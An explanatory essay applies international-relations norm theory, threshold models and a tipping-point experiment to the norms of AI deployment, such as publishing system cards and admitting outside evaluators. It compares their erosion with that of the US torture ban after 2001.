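# How norms about acceptable AI deployment are created, spread and overturned

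## What is a norm, and which norms govern the deployment of AI?

A norm is a shared standard of what is appropriate for actors of a certain kind. Surgeons have norms about consent, and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have norms about deployment. Deployment means putting an AI model to use, whether through public release, restricted access for a few customers, use inside the company or sale to a customer such as an army. People in the industry expect, for example, that a company will test a powerful model before releasing it and publish the results. Leading companies promised at the White House in 2023 to do both, and within two years some had begun to fall short of that promise.

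Most of the cases involve five companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, whose chief executive is Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, a division of Google, develops the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Llama models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. Two American states have sued xAI's parent company, SpaceX, over Grok's image generator, as O'Shei noted in *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (2026).

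A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That definition is imprecise, so lawmakers who need a clear threshold have used the amount of computation as a proxy for capability. California's Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A state department must reconsider that definition every year.

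A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and acting on the results. All five companies have one. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI developers from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

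A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a company publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and known risks. It is mostly the company's own account. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results depended on internal test methods or on configurations the public cannot use. But the card also included results from independent testing by a British government institute.

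### What separates a norm from its neighbours

The standard definition of a norm comes from the study of international politics. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". In their account, norms differ from other rules in having a quality of "oughtness", meaning that people approve of those who keep them and disapprove of those who break them.

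Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, says that a norm needs an actor, an action and a sense that the actor is obliged to perform the action. Members of some society must share all of this, and it must be specific enough for them to identify a violator. "A company that releases a frontier model ought to publish a system card with it" meets these criteria. Jurkovich would call "AI should benefit humanity" a moral principle instead, because it assigns no task to anyone and so nobody can be identified as violating it. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, observes that negotiators often like principles because vague obligations are easier to agree on.

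Unlike a norm, a habit involves no sense that people ought to follow it. Jurkovich's example is that American adults drink coffee in the morning, but nobody shames those who don't. AI companies habitually announce a model with a chart comparing its scores with those of rival models, and leaving out the chart would probably puzzle people more than offend them.

A norm has to be shared, so an engineer's private belief that a release is wrong is not a norm, and neither is a rule that a government has announced but others have not accepted. As Finnemore points out, American denunciations of commercial cyber espionage did not create a norm against it. One began to form when China, Britain and other members of the G20 signed on. People can also feel bound by a norm they dislike. An executive may think system cards are a waste of effort and still not want to be the one who skips them.

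A law also differs from a norm because it exists once a legislature has passed it, whether or not anyone believes in it or has heard of it. Jurkovich recalls that students in her college dormitory streamed films illegally without embarrassment, which broke a law but not a norm. Laws and norms often require the same behavior, though, and lawmakers may write down what an industry already does. California's legislature did so openly in Senate Bill 53. It found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently, and it made the frameworks compulsory for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

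In AI, written commitments are what people most often confuse with norms, because there are so many of them. Google, for example, agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish safety reports, accepted a G7 code of conduct that October, and made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A signature shows that somebody wanted a norm, or wanted to look as if they did. Governments sometimes ratify human rights treaties with no intention of keeping them, and Jurkovich doubts that states face much social penalty for failing to deliver the humanitarian aid they have pledged. Whether the AI pledges became norms therefore depends on what happened when a company broke one.

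### How to tell that a norm exists

Because nobody can observe a shared belief directly, Finnemore and Sikkink propose looking for the justifications actors give for their conduct. For example, the United States kept using land mines in South Korea after a movement against them had gathered strength, but it also kept explaining why it felt compelled to. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that without a norm, the United States would have had no need to mention the mines at all. This test separates the norm from the conduct, so a norm can exist even when actors fall short of it. If norms were identified by compliance instead, they would match behaviour by definition, and nobody could test whether they change it.

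In one AI example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, while advertising it as its most capable model yet. When Nolan and Kahn asked why for *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025), a spokesperson answered on April 2 that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

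Google said first that the report was on its way, and later that it had done what it promised. Both times it took for granted that it had a duty to publish one. The dispute was partly about timing. Google had labelled the first release a "preview" and said that a fuller report would come with the final version, while the lawmakers wanted a model to count as deployed once the public could use it. Senate Bill 53 comes close to the lawmakers' view. It requires a developer to publish its report, which can be a system card, no later than when it makes a new frontier model available for others to use. The law exempts access given mainly for development or evaluation, so a company might still try to delay its report by calling a release a "preview".

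OpenAI gave a different excuse that year for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This argument works only if frontier models do get reports, so OpenAI was affirming the norm while claiming an exemption from it.

The scope of the exemption is open to dispute. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a much more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Mahajan and a co-author objected that Pro was probably the best in the world at several tasks that matter for catastrophic risk. They had "basically assumed" that the three leading American developers would publish at least a card for every such model. A reader then suggested that Pro was the same model run several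 times, with the best answer selected, in which case OpenAI may have thought one card was enough. Mahajan and the co-author softened their post but maintained that testing should cover the whole system a customer can buy.

Jurkovich rejects the justification test. She argues that people also give reasons for good deeds that nobody required of them, so a researcher who collects justifications will mistake generosity for obligation. In her view, a norm exists only if others disapprove when someone breaches it. Her objection is weaker in the land mine case, because the US government was excusing a failure, not explaining a good deed. But corporate press offices will offer an excuse for almost anything a reporter asks about, so it seems safer to look for both excuses and disapproval.

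xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card, and *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company's representatives did not answer when asked whether one existed. If we looked only at how companies justify themselves, this silence would give no evidence of a norm. Yet Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly called the omission "reckless" and a break with what other major developers do. His criticism should be discounted somewhat because he worked for a competitor. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had in fact tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details of the results. So a norm of publishing system cards existed among safety researchers in 2025, but it had only a weak influence on xAI's management. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how norms gain strength over what they call a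 life cycle.

### The norms of AI deployment

Testing a model before release and publishing the results is the best-documented norm, and it survived the lapses of 2025. By late 2026 OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed system cards for an image generator and a cybersecurity model, along with addenda for updates to models already on sale.

A related norm is that a developer should limit access to a model that could help people break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, for instance by allowing only vetted customers to use it.

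The more demanding norm of pausing requires a company to stop training a model, or to withhold it, if the safeguards are inadequate for its dangers. Companies wrote this pledge into their safety frameworks and later retreated from it. The idea has since returned in other forms. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures and published data of the kind Pachocki had released, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on Pachocki's main measure, how well a model predicts text before its later training.

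The norm of refusing certain military uses, especially weapons work, is more about the customer and the purpose than about the model. Senate Bill 53 does not support this norm, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

Under the norm of admitting outside evaluators, a developer should let independent experts check its claims, but how much those experts may see and publish is unsettled. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave it a high degree of access but then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic says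 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

### Who can move a norm

An influential actor is a person or body whose conduct others copy or must respond to because of its office, prestige or market position. Finnemore writes that others tend to follow when such actors publicly embrace a norm, but that the most powerful actors are not always the best advocates. Canada and a coalition of civil society groups led the campaign against land mines over the objections of stronger states, and succeeded partly because nobody suspected them of seeking a geopolitical advantage. An AI executive who calls for restraint rarely has that trust.

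Heads of companies do decide whether to ship. A release without a system card sets a precedent for rivals, whatever the executive says about it. Company heads can also propose rules for everyone, as Amodei did in November 2026. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the principles Amodei wants in law, including outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

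Leading researchers usually cannot block a release, but they have influence because outsiders respect their expertise and employers find it hard to replace. They use that influence by criticising in public, as Marks did, by proposing standards, or by leaving. In February 2026, several people who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, 2026).

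Presidents and ministers can summon companies and ask for promises, which is how the Biden administration obtained the 2023 commitments. They can turn a norm into law or sue a company that breaks one. They can also make a norm seem out of date. At a Paris summit in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety, and Nolan and Kahn listed the changed political climate as one possible reason companies were backing away from their pledges.

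Large customers exert influence through contracts. They can insist that a seller add or drop a safeguard, and buy elsewhere if it refuses. Similar pressure helped spread a voluntary American cybersecurity framework, since firms could adopt it to build trust in their supply chains and with governments. A defence ministry is unusual because it is both a very large customer and part of the government that regulates the seller.

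## How does a norm begin and spread?

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, a few people try to persuade others to accept a new standard. If support reaches a tipping point, a norm cascade follows, in which the norm spreads rapidly and further actors adopt it largely because others have. A successful cascade ends in internalisation, when people follow the norm without giving it much thought.

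The model comes from research on the world's nearly two hundred states. It may also fit companies, because legal scholars independently found the same pattern in social norms within the United States. But only about five companies are at the frontier of AI, so one company's choice matters far more than one state's usually does.

### Emergence

A norm entrepreneur is someone who tries to persuade others to accept a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, became one after his experience of the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what is now the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention and its rule that armies should treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals. Commanders were used to treating captured medics and their supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant's group had to convince them that they could spare medics and still win.

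A new norm usually conflicts with an older one. Norm entrepreneurs therefore spend much of their effort on framing, choosing words and images that make a familiar practice look wrong. Sometimes they break existing rules on purpose, as campaigners for women's suffrage did when they chained themselves to fences, broke windows and refused to pay taxes.

Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain the motives of norm entrepreneurs without empathy, altruism or sincere belief in a cause. They add that many of these entrepreneurs do act in their own interest, but they understand that interest in a new way and must first persuade others to share their view. The motives of an AI executive who proposes a safety rule are harder to read, since the rule may also burden a rival.

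Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a platform. Some build one for the purpose, as Dunant did. Others work inside an existing organisation, whose other business affects which norms they can promote. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. A safety team inside an AI company is in a similar position, since its platform is a business with products to sell.

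Platforms differ in the pressure they can apply. The World Bank has leverage over poor countries that want its money. A network of campaign groups facing a powerful government can only persuade, relying mainly on information and access to the press and officials. Most entrepreneurs eventually need governments on their side, but there are exceptions. Environmental activists, for example, campaigned directly against McDonald's over its clamshell sandwich containers.

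In most cases, states write an emerging norm into international rules before it reaches a tipping point. Written rules define what counts as a breach and how to respond to one. The rules on chemical and biological weapons, for instance, helped states coordinate sanctions against Iraq after the Gulf War. But women's suffrage spread without such rules. Latin America had an intergovernmental commission on women from 1928, but the norm spread rapidly in much the same way in regions that had no similar body.

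### The tipping point

The suffrage campaign began at a convention in Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848. By 1930, twenty states had given women the vote, and about 48 more did so in the following twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink take these figures from a statistical study by Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, who also found that no country adopted women's suffrage before 1930 without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but that countries did so without such pressure after 1930.

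This change in reasons is better evidence of a tipping point than the acceleration. The world had roughly 60 states in 1930, since twenty were about a third of the total. By 1950, 68 had adopted suffrage, so some of the later adopters must have been new countries, which may have had no established voting rules to defend.

The second case moved much faster. By May 1997 about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines. That December 124 states signed the treaty, by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, although they mistakenly write "ratified". The United Nations disarmament office's *Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* gives 122 signatures at the Ottawa ceremony. Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty* adds the Holy See and two Pacific island dependencies to that number. Overheid.nl's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*,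 a Dutch government register, lists 123 signatories by the end of the month, of which only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius had ratified.

The error matters because signing did not make a state a party to the treaty. Still, most governments did become parties. According to the register, 58 states had ratified or acceded by the end of 1998, and well over a hundred more have done so since, although five European states have recently withdrawn. The cascade was therefore real, but the commitments took longer to become binding than the original account implies.

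Finnemore and Sikkink conclude from such cases that, as a rule of thumb, a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. They also suggest using the number of ratifications a treaty needs to take effect as a rough measure of critical mass. The two measures differ for the land mine treaty, which needed 40 ratifications, far fewer than a third of all states. It got them in the second half of 1998, months after the rush to sign.

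A norm's spread also depends on which states adopt it. A critical state is one whose absence would compromise the norm's purpose. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their decision in mid-1997 to support the ban probably helped it spread rapidly, whereas support from a state that neither made nor used mines would have added little. Some states are critical because of their moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can still spread without every critical state, as the land mine ban did even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

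A norm can spread even if the most powerful states don't adopt it first. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led on women's suffrage, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later.

A norm of withholding dangerous AI models depends on nearly every frontier developer, because any one of them could release what the others hold back. Pledges from a hundred smaller firms would not make much difference. A norm of publishing system cards depends less on full participation, since each card is useful even if one company refuses to write any.

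### Cascade and internalisation

Once a norm reaches its tipping point, its supporters pressure others to adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialisation, and they reject the common comparison with contagion because it makes the process sound passive. Governments praise states that conform and criticise those that don't, sometimes adding sanctions or incentives. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach their soldiers the new rules, and it publicised violations.

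They give three motives for yielding to this pressure. The first is legitimacy, because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it, so foreign approval helps it stay in power. The second is conformity, the wish to show that one belongs to a group. The third is esteem, since leaders want to think well of themselves and want others to think well of them. When Samuel Marks complained that xAI had broken with other major developers' practices, he was appealing to conformity and esteem.

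Leaders can act on any of these motives without believing in the norm, so a norm can spread faster than belief in it. Belief may come later, through professional training or habit. Medical schools, for example, teach doctors to value life above all else. As governments hire more professionals, government policies begin to reflect what those professions value. Repeated cooperation on technical tasks can have a similar effect, because it builds trust and people gradually identify with their partners.

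An internalised norm is powerful because hardly anyone thinks of breaking it. Few people now discuss whether women should vote or whether armies should spare medics. Such norms are hard to detect for the same reason, so looking for justifications works best on norms that are still in dispute. AI companies and their critics still argue about when a system card is due, so that norm is not yet internalised.

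### Which norms succeed

Many norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink collect several explanations, which they offer as hypotheses for others to test.

Whether a norm spreads depends partly on the norm itself. Clear and specific norms should do better than vague ones, and so should norms that have already survived challenges. Keck and Sikkink argue that norms spread well when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially if the link between the act and the harm is short, and that norms of legal equality also spread well. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, failed. Norms against smoking also grew stronger once the public learned that smoke harms bystanders.

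By this reasoning, a norm against AI tools that make sexual images of real people should spread more easily than a norm of pausing AI development, because the images directly harm identifiable people. A pause is meant to prevent a disaster that has not happened, and experts dispute the chain of events that would lead to it.

Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, doubts that a norm's content determines whether it spreads. In his view these weapons are no more terrible than others that armies use freely. He thinks it helped the ban that people associated them with poison, which states had already prohibited. Campaigners can create such associations deliberately. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress while they used that name, since many societies value male circumcision. They did much better when they called the practice genital mutilation and presented it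 as violence against women.

Another hypothesis is that states tend to copy countries that look successful. Governments that feel insecure about their standing may also adopt new norms most eagerly, which is how one scholar explains why Japan was more open than Germany to international norms about refugees. Wars and depressions may discredit the norms of the losing side and make room for alternatives.

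Finnemore and Sikkink suspect that norms now spread faster. By their estimate, women's suffrage took eighty years to emerge as a norm and another forty to cascade, whereas the norm against violence toward women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty. They admit the evidence for a general acceleration is inconclusive.

### Why a cascade can stop at one company

A simple mathematical model shows how adoption by a few can lead to adoption by all, and why it often doesn't. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) considered people who watch what others do before deciding whether to do it themselves. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will, because the benefits of acting then begin to exceed the costs. His main example was a crowd of 100 people who might start a riot, but the model works for any yes-or-no choice of this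 kind.

Suppose ten companies are deciding whether to publish a safety framework. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others that must publish before it will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The company with threshold 0 publishes whatever the others do. The company with threshold 1 then publishes because one other has. Two have now published, which is enough for the company with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have published.

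If the company with threshold 1 instead needed to see two others publish, the first company would still publish, but nobody would follow because every remaining company would be waiting for at least two. The industry would end up with one safety framework instead of ten, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

In Granovetter's notation, F(x) is the share of the group whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) is the share that has acted by round t. Everyone whose threshold the current total satisfies acts in the next round, so

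r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops when F(r) = r. If we count companies instead of shares, F(1) is 2 in the first industry, so the norm keeps spreading, but F(1) is 1 in the second, so the norm stops at one company.

A journalist would probably call the first industry responsible and the second reckless, although nine of the ten companies are identical. Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals want from what the group does, and this also applies when every company in an industry has adopted a rule. The company with threshold 9 may have published a framework only to avoid being the last without one, and it could be the first to follow if others drop the rule.

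The result does not depend on evenly spaced thresholds. Granovetter also gave his crowd of 100 a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25. About six people rioted when the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, was just under 12.2, and almost everyone rioted when it was just above that. He could find no obvious sociological explanation for the jump.

The model does not explain where thresholds come from. Norm entrepreneurs can lower them through persuasion. In the stalled industry, an entrepreneur who persuaded one company to lower its threshold from 2 to 1 would lead all nine holdouts to adopt the norm. The basic version also gives every actor equal influence, though Granovetter showed how to give some people's actions extra weight.

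Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, questioned the assumption that people obey their thresholds exactly. In their simulations, a person may act a little early or late, or drop out again. The chance of acting is 50% when participation equals the person's threshold, and it rises smoothly as participation grows. A little of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's model, because sooner or later somebody acted early and filled the gap between thresholds that would have stopped the spread.

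The effect was much stronger in large groups, however. Under the paper's formula, at the lower of its two main noise levels, a person in a crowd of 100 who is waiting for two rioters and sees one has a 45% chance of joining in the next round. A company in the same position in an industry of ten has a 12% chance, because the one missing company is a tenth of the industry. A small industry therefore stays closer to the fragile case that Granovetter described, which makes predictions about AI harder.

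### An experiment with committed minorities

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a tipping point among real people. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The partners each typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', and did not know their group's size. Every group soon settled on a single name.

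The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. Each of the five trials had one group in which confederates made up less than 25% of the population and one in which they made up at least 25%. The old name survived in all five groups with smaller minorities, where on average only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, most of the ordinary participants switched. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of them, and a minority of 31% won over everyone.

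The largest minority to fail was 21% of its group, and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one trial, a single extra confederate made the difference. Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose the name that would have earned them the most in their recent encounters. Below the tipping point, a few people switch but then switch back because they keep meeting partners who use the old name. Above it, each person who switches makes others more likely to switch too.

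Earlier estimates of the critical mass ranged from 10% to 40%, and Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be universal. In their model, the critical mass is larger when people have longer memories, though it stays well below half. It rises only slightly if people are biased towards the established convention.

A costly safety rule differs from a naming game in ways that probably matter more than memory. One name is as good as another once everybody uses it, and a player who sees that most partners have switched earns more by switching too. Safety testing takes time and reduces a company's sales even when all its rivals do it. A company that skips the tests while its rivals run them may gain customers by releasing first, so wider adoption can make defection more tempting. The confederates also had no reason to give up, whereas a company pays for its commitment as long as it keeps it.

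The experiment is a better guide to the parts of AI safety that involve coordination, such as a shared format for system cards or common names for levels of danger, than to restraint that requires sacrifice. It shows that a determined minority can move a majority when those who switch benefit. It gives no reason to expect that two frontier developers out of five could bring about a pause by example alone.

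### Objections to the life cycle

Counting a norm's adopters assumes that they have all adopted the same thing. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence note in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* that early research, including Finnemore and Sikkink's, treated norms as fixed objects that a state could adopt "as is". Later studies found that adopters reinterpret them. For instance, regional organisations in Southeast Asia and West Africa both adopted a norm of "people-oriented governance", but understood and acted on it differently because each had its own established ways of working. Google and British lawmakers similarly disagreed about what the norm of publishing system cards required for Google's "preview" release.

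Finnemore and Sikkink partly anticipated this. They wrote that domestic politics filters international norms, so states vary in how they interpret and obey them. But they expected the influence of domestic politics to fade once a norm was part of international institutions. The later researchers think a norm's meaning stays open to dispute even then.

Another objection is that norms do not always begin with an entrepreneur or pass through the stages in order. Some scholars who study the routines of diplomats and officials argue that much change starts with small improvisations that nobody intends as reform. Bernstein and colleagues therefore treat norms and practices as separate, and either can change first. People may depart from a rule by accident, or develop new skills and methods that no longer fit it. For example, an AI company that updates its models every few weeks could weaken the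 norm of publishing system cards by treating each update as too small to need one. People inside an organisation may not notice such a change. UN peacekeepers often describe continuity in how they have operated over the years, while outside observers see marked differences.

Finnemore and Sikkink say that many norms never reach the tipping point, that written rules may come before or after a cascade begins, and that changes in procedure can lead to "gradual and inadvertent" agreement. Their sequence has no stage for decline, and an established norm appears in it mainly as the standard that newer norms must compete against.

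The most serious weakness is that researchers chose the tipping points, 1930 and May 1997, after they knew that many more states had followed. If support for the land mine ban had stalled at 60 states, nobody would have called that number a critical mass. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that earlier research had neither explained why norms tip nor offered a way to predict where or when they would. They describe their own hypotheses, including the one-third rule, as tentative.

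Prediction has not become much easier since. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* calls it "a major challenge" and attributes the difficulty to a lack of experimental data for comparing competing models. Granovetter's model suggests that a forecaster would also need to know every actor's threshold. Experimenters can control or estimate thresholds in a laboratory, but AI executives have good reasons to conceal how many rivals they would wait for, and they may not know the number themselves until those rivals have acted.

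## How does a norm weaken, and can it die?

Finnemore and Sikkink's model of the norm life cycle ends at internalisation, so later scholars had to explain decline separately. Norm erosion is a norm's loss of influence through unpunished breaches, narrower interpretation or open rejection. Scholars of erosion often discuss the United States, which helped draft the treaties that ban torture but tortured suspected terrorists after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

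### Accounts of erosion

In *Norm regress* (2007) and a 2009 article of nearly the same name, McKeown extended the norm life cycle to cover decline. He argued that key members of President George W. Bush's administration were "norm revisionists", who campaigned against an established norm much as entrepreneurs campaign for a new one. The land mine campaigners had presented a security question as a humanitarian one. Bush's officials did the reverse with torture, presenting it as a necessary tool in a war on terrorism. When enough people accept such arguments, the norm enters a crisis of legitimacy. McKeown thought the ban on torture had reached that point inside the United States, and that it might do so worldwide if liberal states tortured again.

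The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, was not convinced. McKeown relied heavily on the American public's apathy, but Carpenter thought other governments' reactions were a better indicator. She also suggested that when a respected state breaks a norm, the state's moral authority may suffer as much as the norm does. Similarly, when a leading AI company drops a safeguard, its rivals may conclude that the safeguard is optional, or only that the company is less trustworthy than they thought.

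Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, asked why some norms disappear after a challenge while others only shrink. In their account, both outcomes require challengers who are stronger than the norm's defenders. Which outcome follows depends on how precise the norm is and whether its environment is changing. A vague norm in a stable environment survives, because the challengers can reinterpret it to cover less. A precise norm is hard to reinterpret, so it dies if its environment changes. If this account is right, the precision that may help a norm spread can also make it more likely to die later.

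In *How Norms Die*, Fazal and Gunitsky describe a slow way and a fast way for a norm to die. In the slow way, states challenge the norm "at the edges", and it weakens if its main supporters let the breaches go unpunished. In 2014, Russia annexed Crimea, not the whole of Ukraine, and justified this by appealing to another norm, self-determination. Other states objected, but less forcefully than Russia had acted. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 fits this account, although nobody can know whether a firmer response in 2014 would have prevented it.

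A norm can collapse quickly when powerful states stop regarding the practice it permits as legitimate, often after a shock such as a world war. European colonialism was accepted for centuries but became unacceptable soon after 1945, partly because both superpowers opposed it.

None of this explains why some disputes leave a norm stronger. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) suggest in *Things we lost in the fire* that it depends on what people are arguing about. They may disagree over whether a norm applies to a situation and what it requires there, or over whether the norm is valid at all. Disagreement about application is normal, because nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case, and it can make the rule clearer. In 2005, for example, UN members accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes. When Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after a cyclone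 in 2008, France's foreign minister tried to invoke that responsibility. Other governments disagreed, and the argument clarified that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters.

Countries had stopped commercial whaling by the end of the 1980s, under a moratorium passed in 1982. The norm weakened later, when the argument moved from how to apply the ban to whether a ban was justified. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, found the same pattern across six cases, including torture and the slave trade. Norms tended to hold when challengers disputed only how to apply them, provided the dispute did not become permanent. By this standard, Google did little harm to the norm of publishing system cards when it argued that a "preview" model could be released before its card. A company would do more harm by arguing that nobody should have to publish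 one.

### The torture ban after 2001

Before 2001 the American rule against torture was unusually clear. The United States ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1994 and made torture a felony. In 1999 its government told a UN committee, "No exceptional circumstances may be invoked as a justification of torture."

Kutz (2014), in an article also called *How Norms Die*, adds that military interrogators learned in training that the ban on torture was absolute, and took pride in getting information without breaking it. The Clinton administration did send captives to allies who were willing to torture them, but Kutz takes this as a sign that the ban had force at home, because officials tried to keep their involvement deniable.

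After the attacks, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Department had two psychologists develop interrogation methods from a programme that taught American soldiers to resist torture. The methods included waterboarding, or simulated drowning. Because they were probably criminal, Justice Department lawyers led by John Yoo, working under the direction of David Addington, an aide to Vice President Dick Cheney, wrote memos to give the administration the legal cover it needed. Torture is a crime of specific intent, so an interrogator who had relied on official legal advice in good faith would have a defence.

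*Breaking the Ban* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) identifies three arguments in the memos and reports that government lawyers wrote between August 2002 and September 2003. The lawyers said that the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners from torture absolutely, did not apply to the conflict in Afghanistan. They redefined torture so narrowly that it excluded the methods the administration wanted to use. They also claimed that the president could override domestic and international law to authorise torture, which, if accepted, made the other two arguments almost unnecessary.

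In public, officials disputed only how the norm applied. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said in 2005 that the United States did not "permit, tolerate, or condone torture under any circumstances". Schmidt and Sikkink call the policy "covert validity contestation", because a ban that allows no exceptions loses its core once a president can make one. Their finding complicates Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction, since a government can undermine a norm while appearing to argue only about definitions. It also poses a problem for Panke and Petersohn's account, because determined lawyers reinterpreted this norm even though it was precise.

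The administration retreated in stages. The Justice Department withdrew the memos in 2004, after objections from inside and outside the government, but the abuse continued in secret prisons until late 2007. In 2005 the administration obtained a law that Schmidt and Sikkink describe as giving officials retroactive immunity.

President Barack Obama restored the written rule on January 22, 2009, two days after taking office. His executive order limited interrogators to methods in the Army Field Manual, and his administration rescinded the key legal opinions but did not restore accountability. Kutz wrote in 2014 that nobody in the CIA or the military had faced criminal punishment for the abuse, apart from a few low-ranking soldiers at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The only successful prosecution of other American officials was in Italy, where a court tried 23 Americans in their absence and convicted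 them of kidnapping a man whom Egypt then tortured.

Obama's order also did not restore public opposition to torture. In November 2001, 66% of Americans polled said they could not imagine supporting the torture of terrorism suspects in any scenario. By 2009 only 25% said torture was never justified, and in 2011, two years after the order, 53% supported its occasional or routine use. The pollsters asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain, but opinion seems to have moved away from official policy after 2009.

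### Why the ban gave way

Kutz argues that an absolute prohibition keeps an option out of the discussion altogether, so nobody adds up its benefits. After the attacks, frightened policymakers began to compare the American lives that torture might save with the harm it would do. Kutz calls this the "utilitarianism of fear". If the feared attack is catastrophic enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it outweighs any harm from torture, and policymakers come to see the prohibition as an obstacle to get around.

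Kutz's explanation also depends on who made the decision. Professional interrogators and many military lawyers resisted torture because they regarded it as dishonourable, but civilian leaders, who answered to voters and did not share their code of honour, sidelined them. Kutz concludes that democracies are good at adopting humanitarian norms but struggle to keep them in a panic.

He limits his claim to norms about the state's use of force, but arguments for dropping an AI safeguard can take the same form. If a rival's victory in the AI race would be a catastrophe, almost any restraint that slows a company down begins to look negotiable.

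*How Norms Die: A Response* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014), a reply to Kutz, questions whether the norm against torture was ever strong. It argues that nobody had needed torture during the secure 1990s, so nobody had tested the ban. On this view, such norms depend on reciprocity. Governments abandon them when they think they are fighting to the death or when the enemy ignores the same norms, and both conditions held in the fight against al-Qaeda.

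Reciprocity probably mattered, since Kutz himself reports that American interrogators worried about what would happen to captured Americans. But al-Qaeda was no more likely to reciprocate in 2009 than in 2002, and the United States restored the ban on torture anyway.

### Dead, dormant or changed

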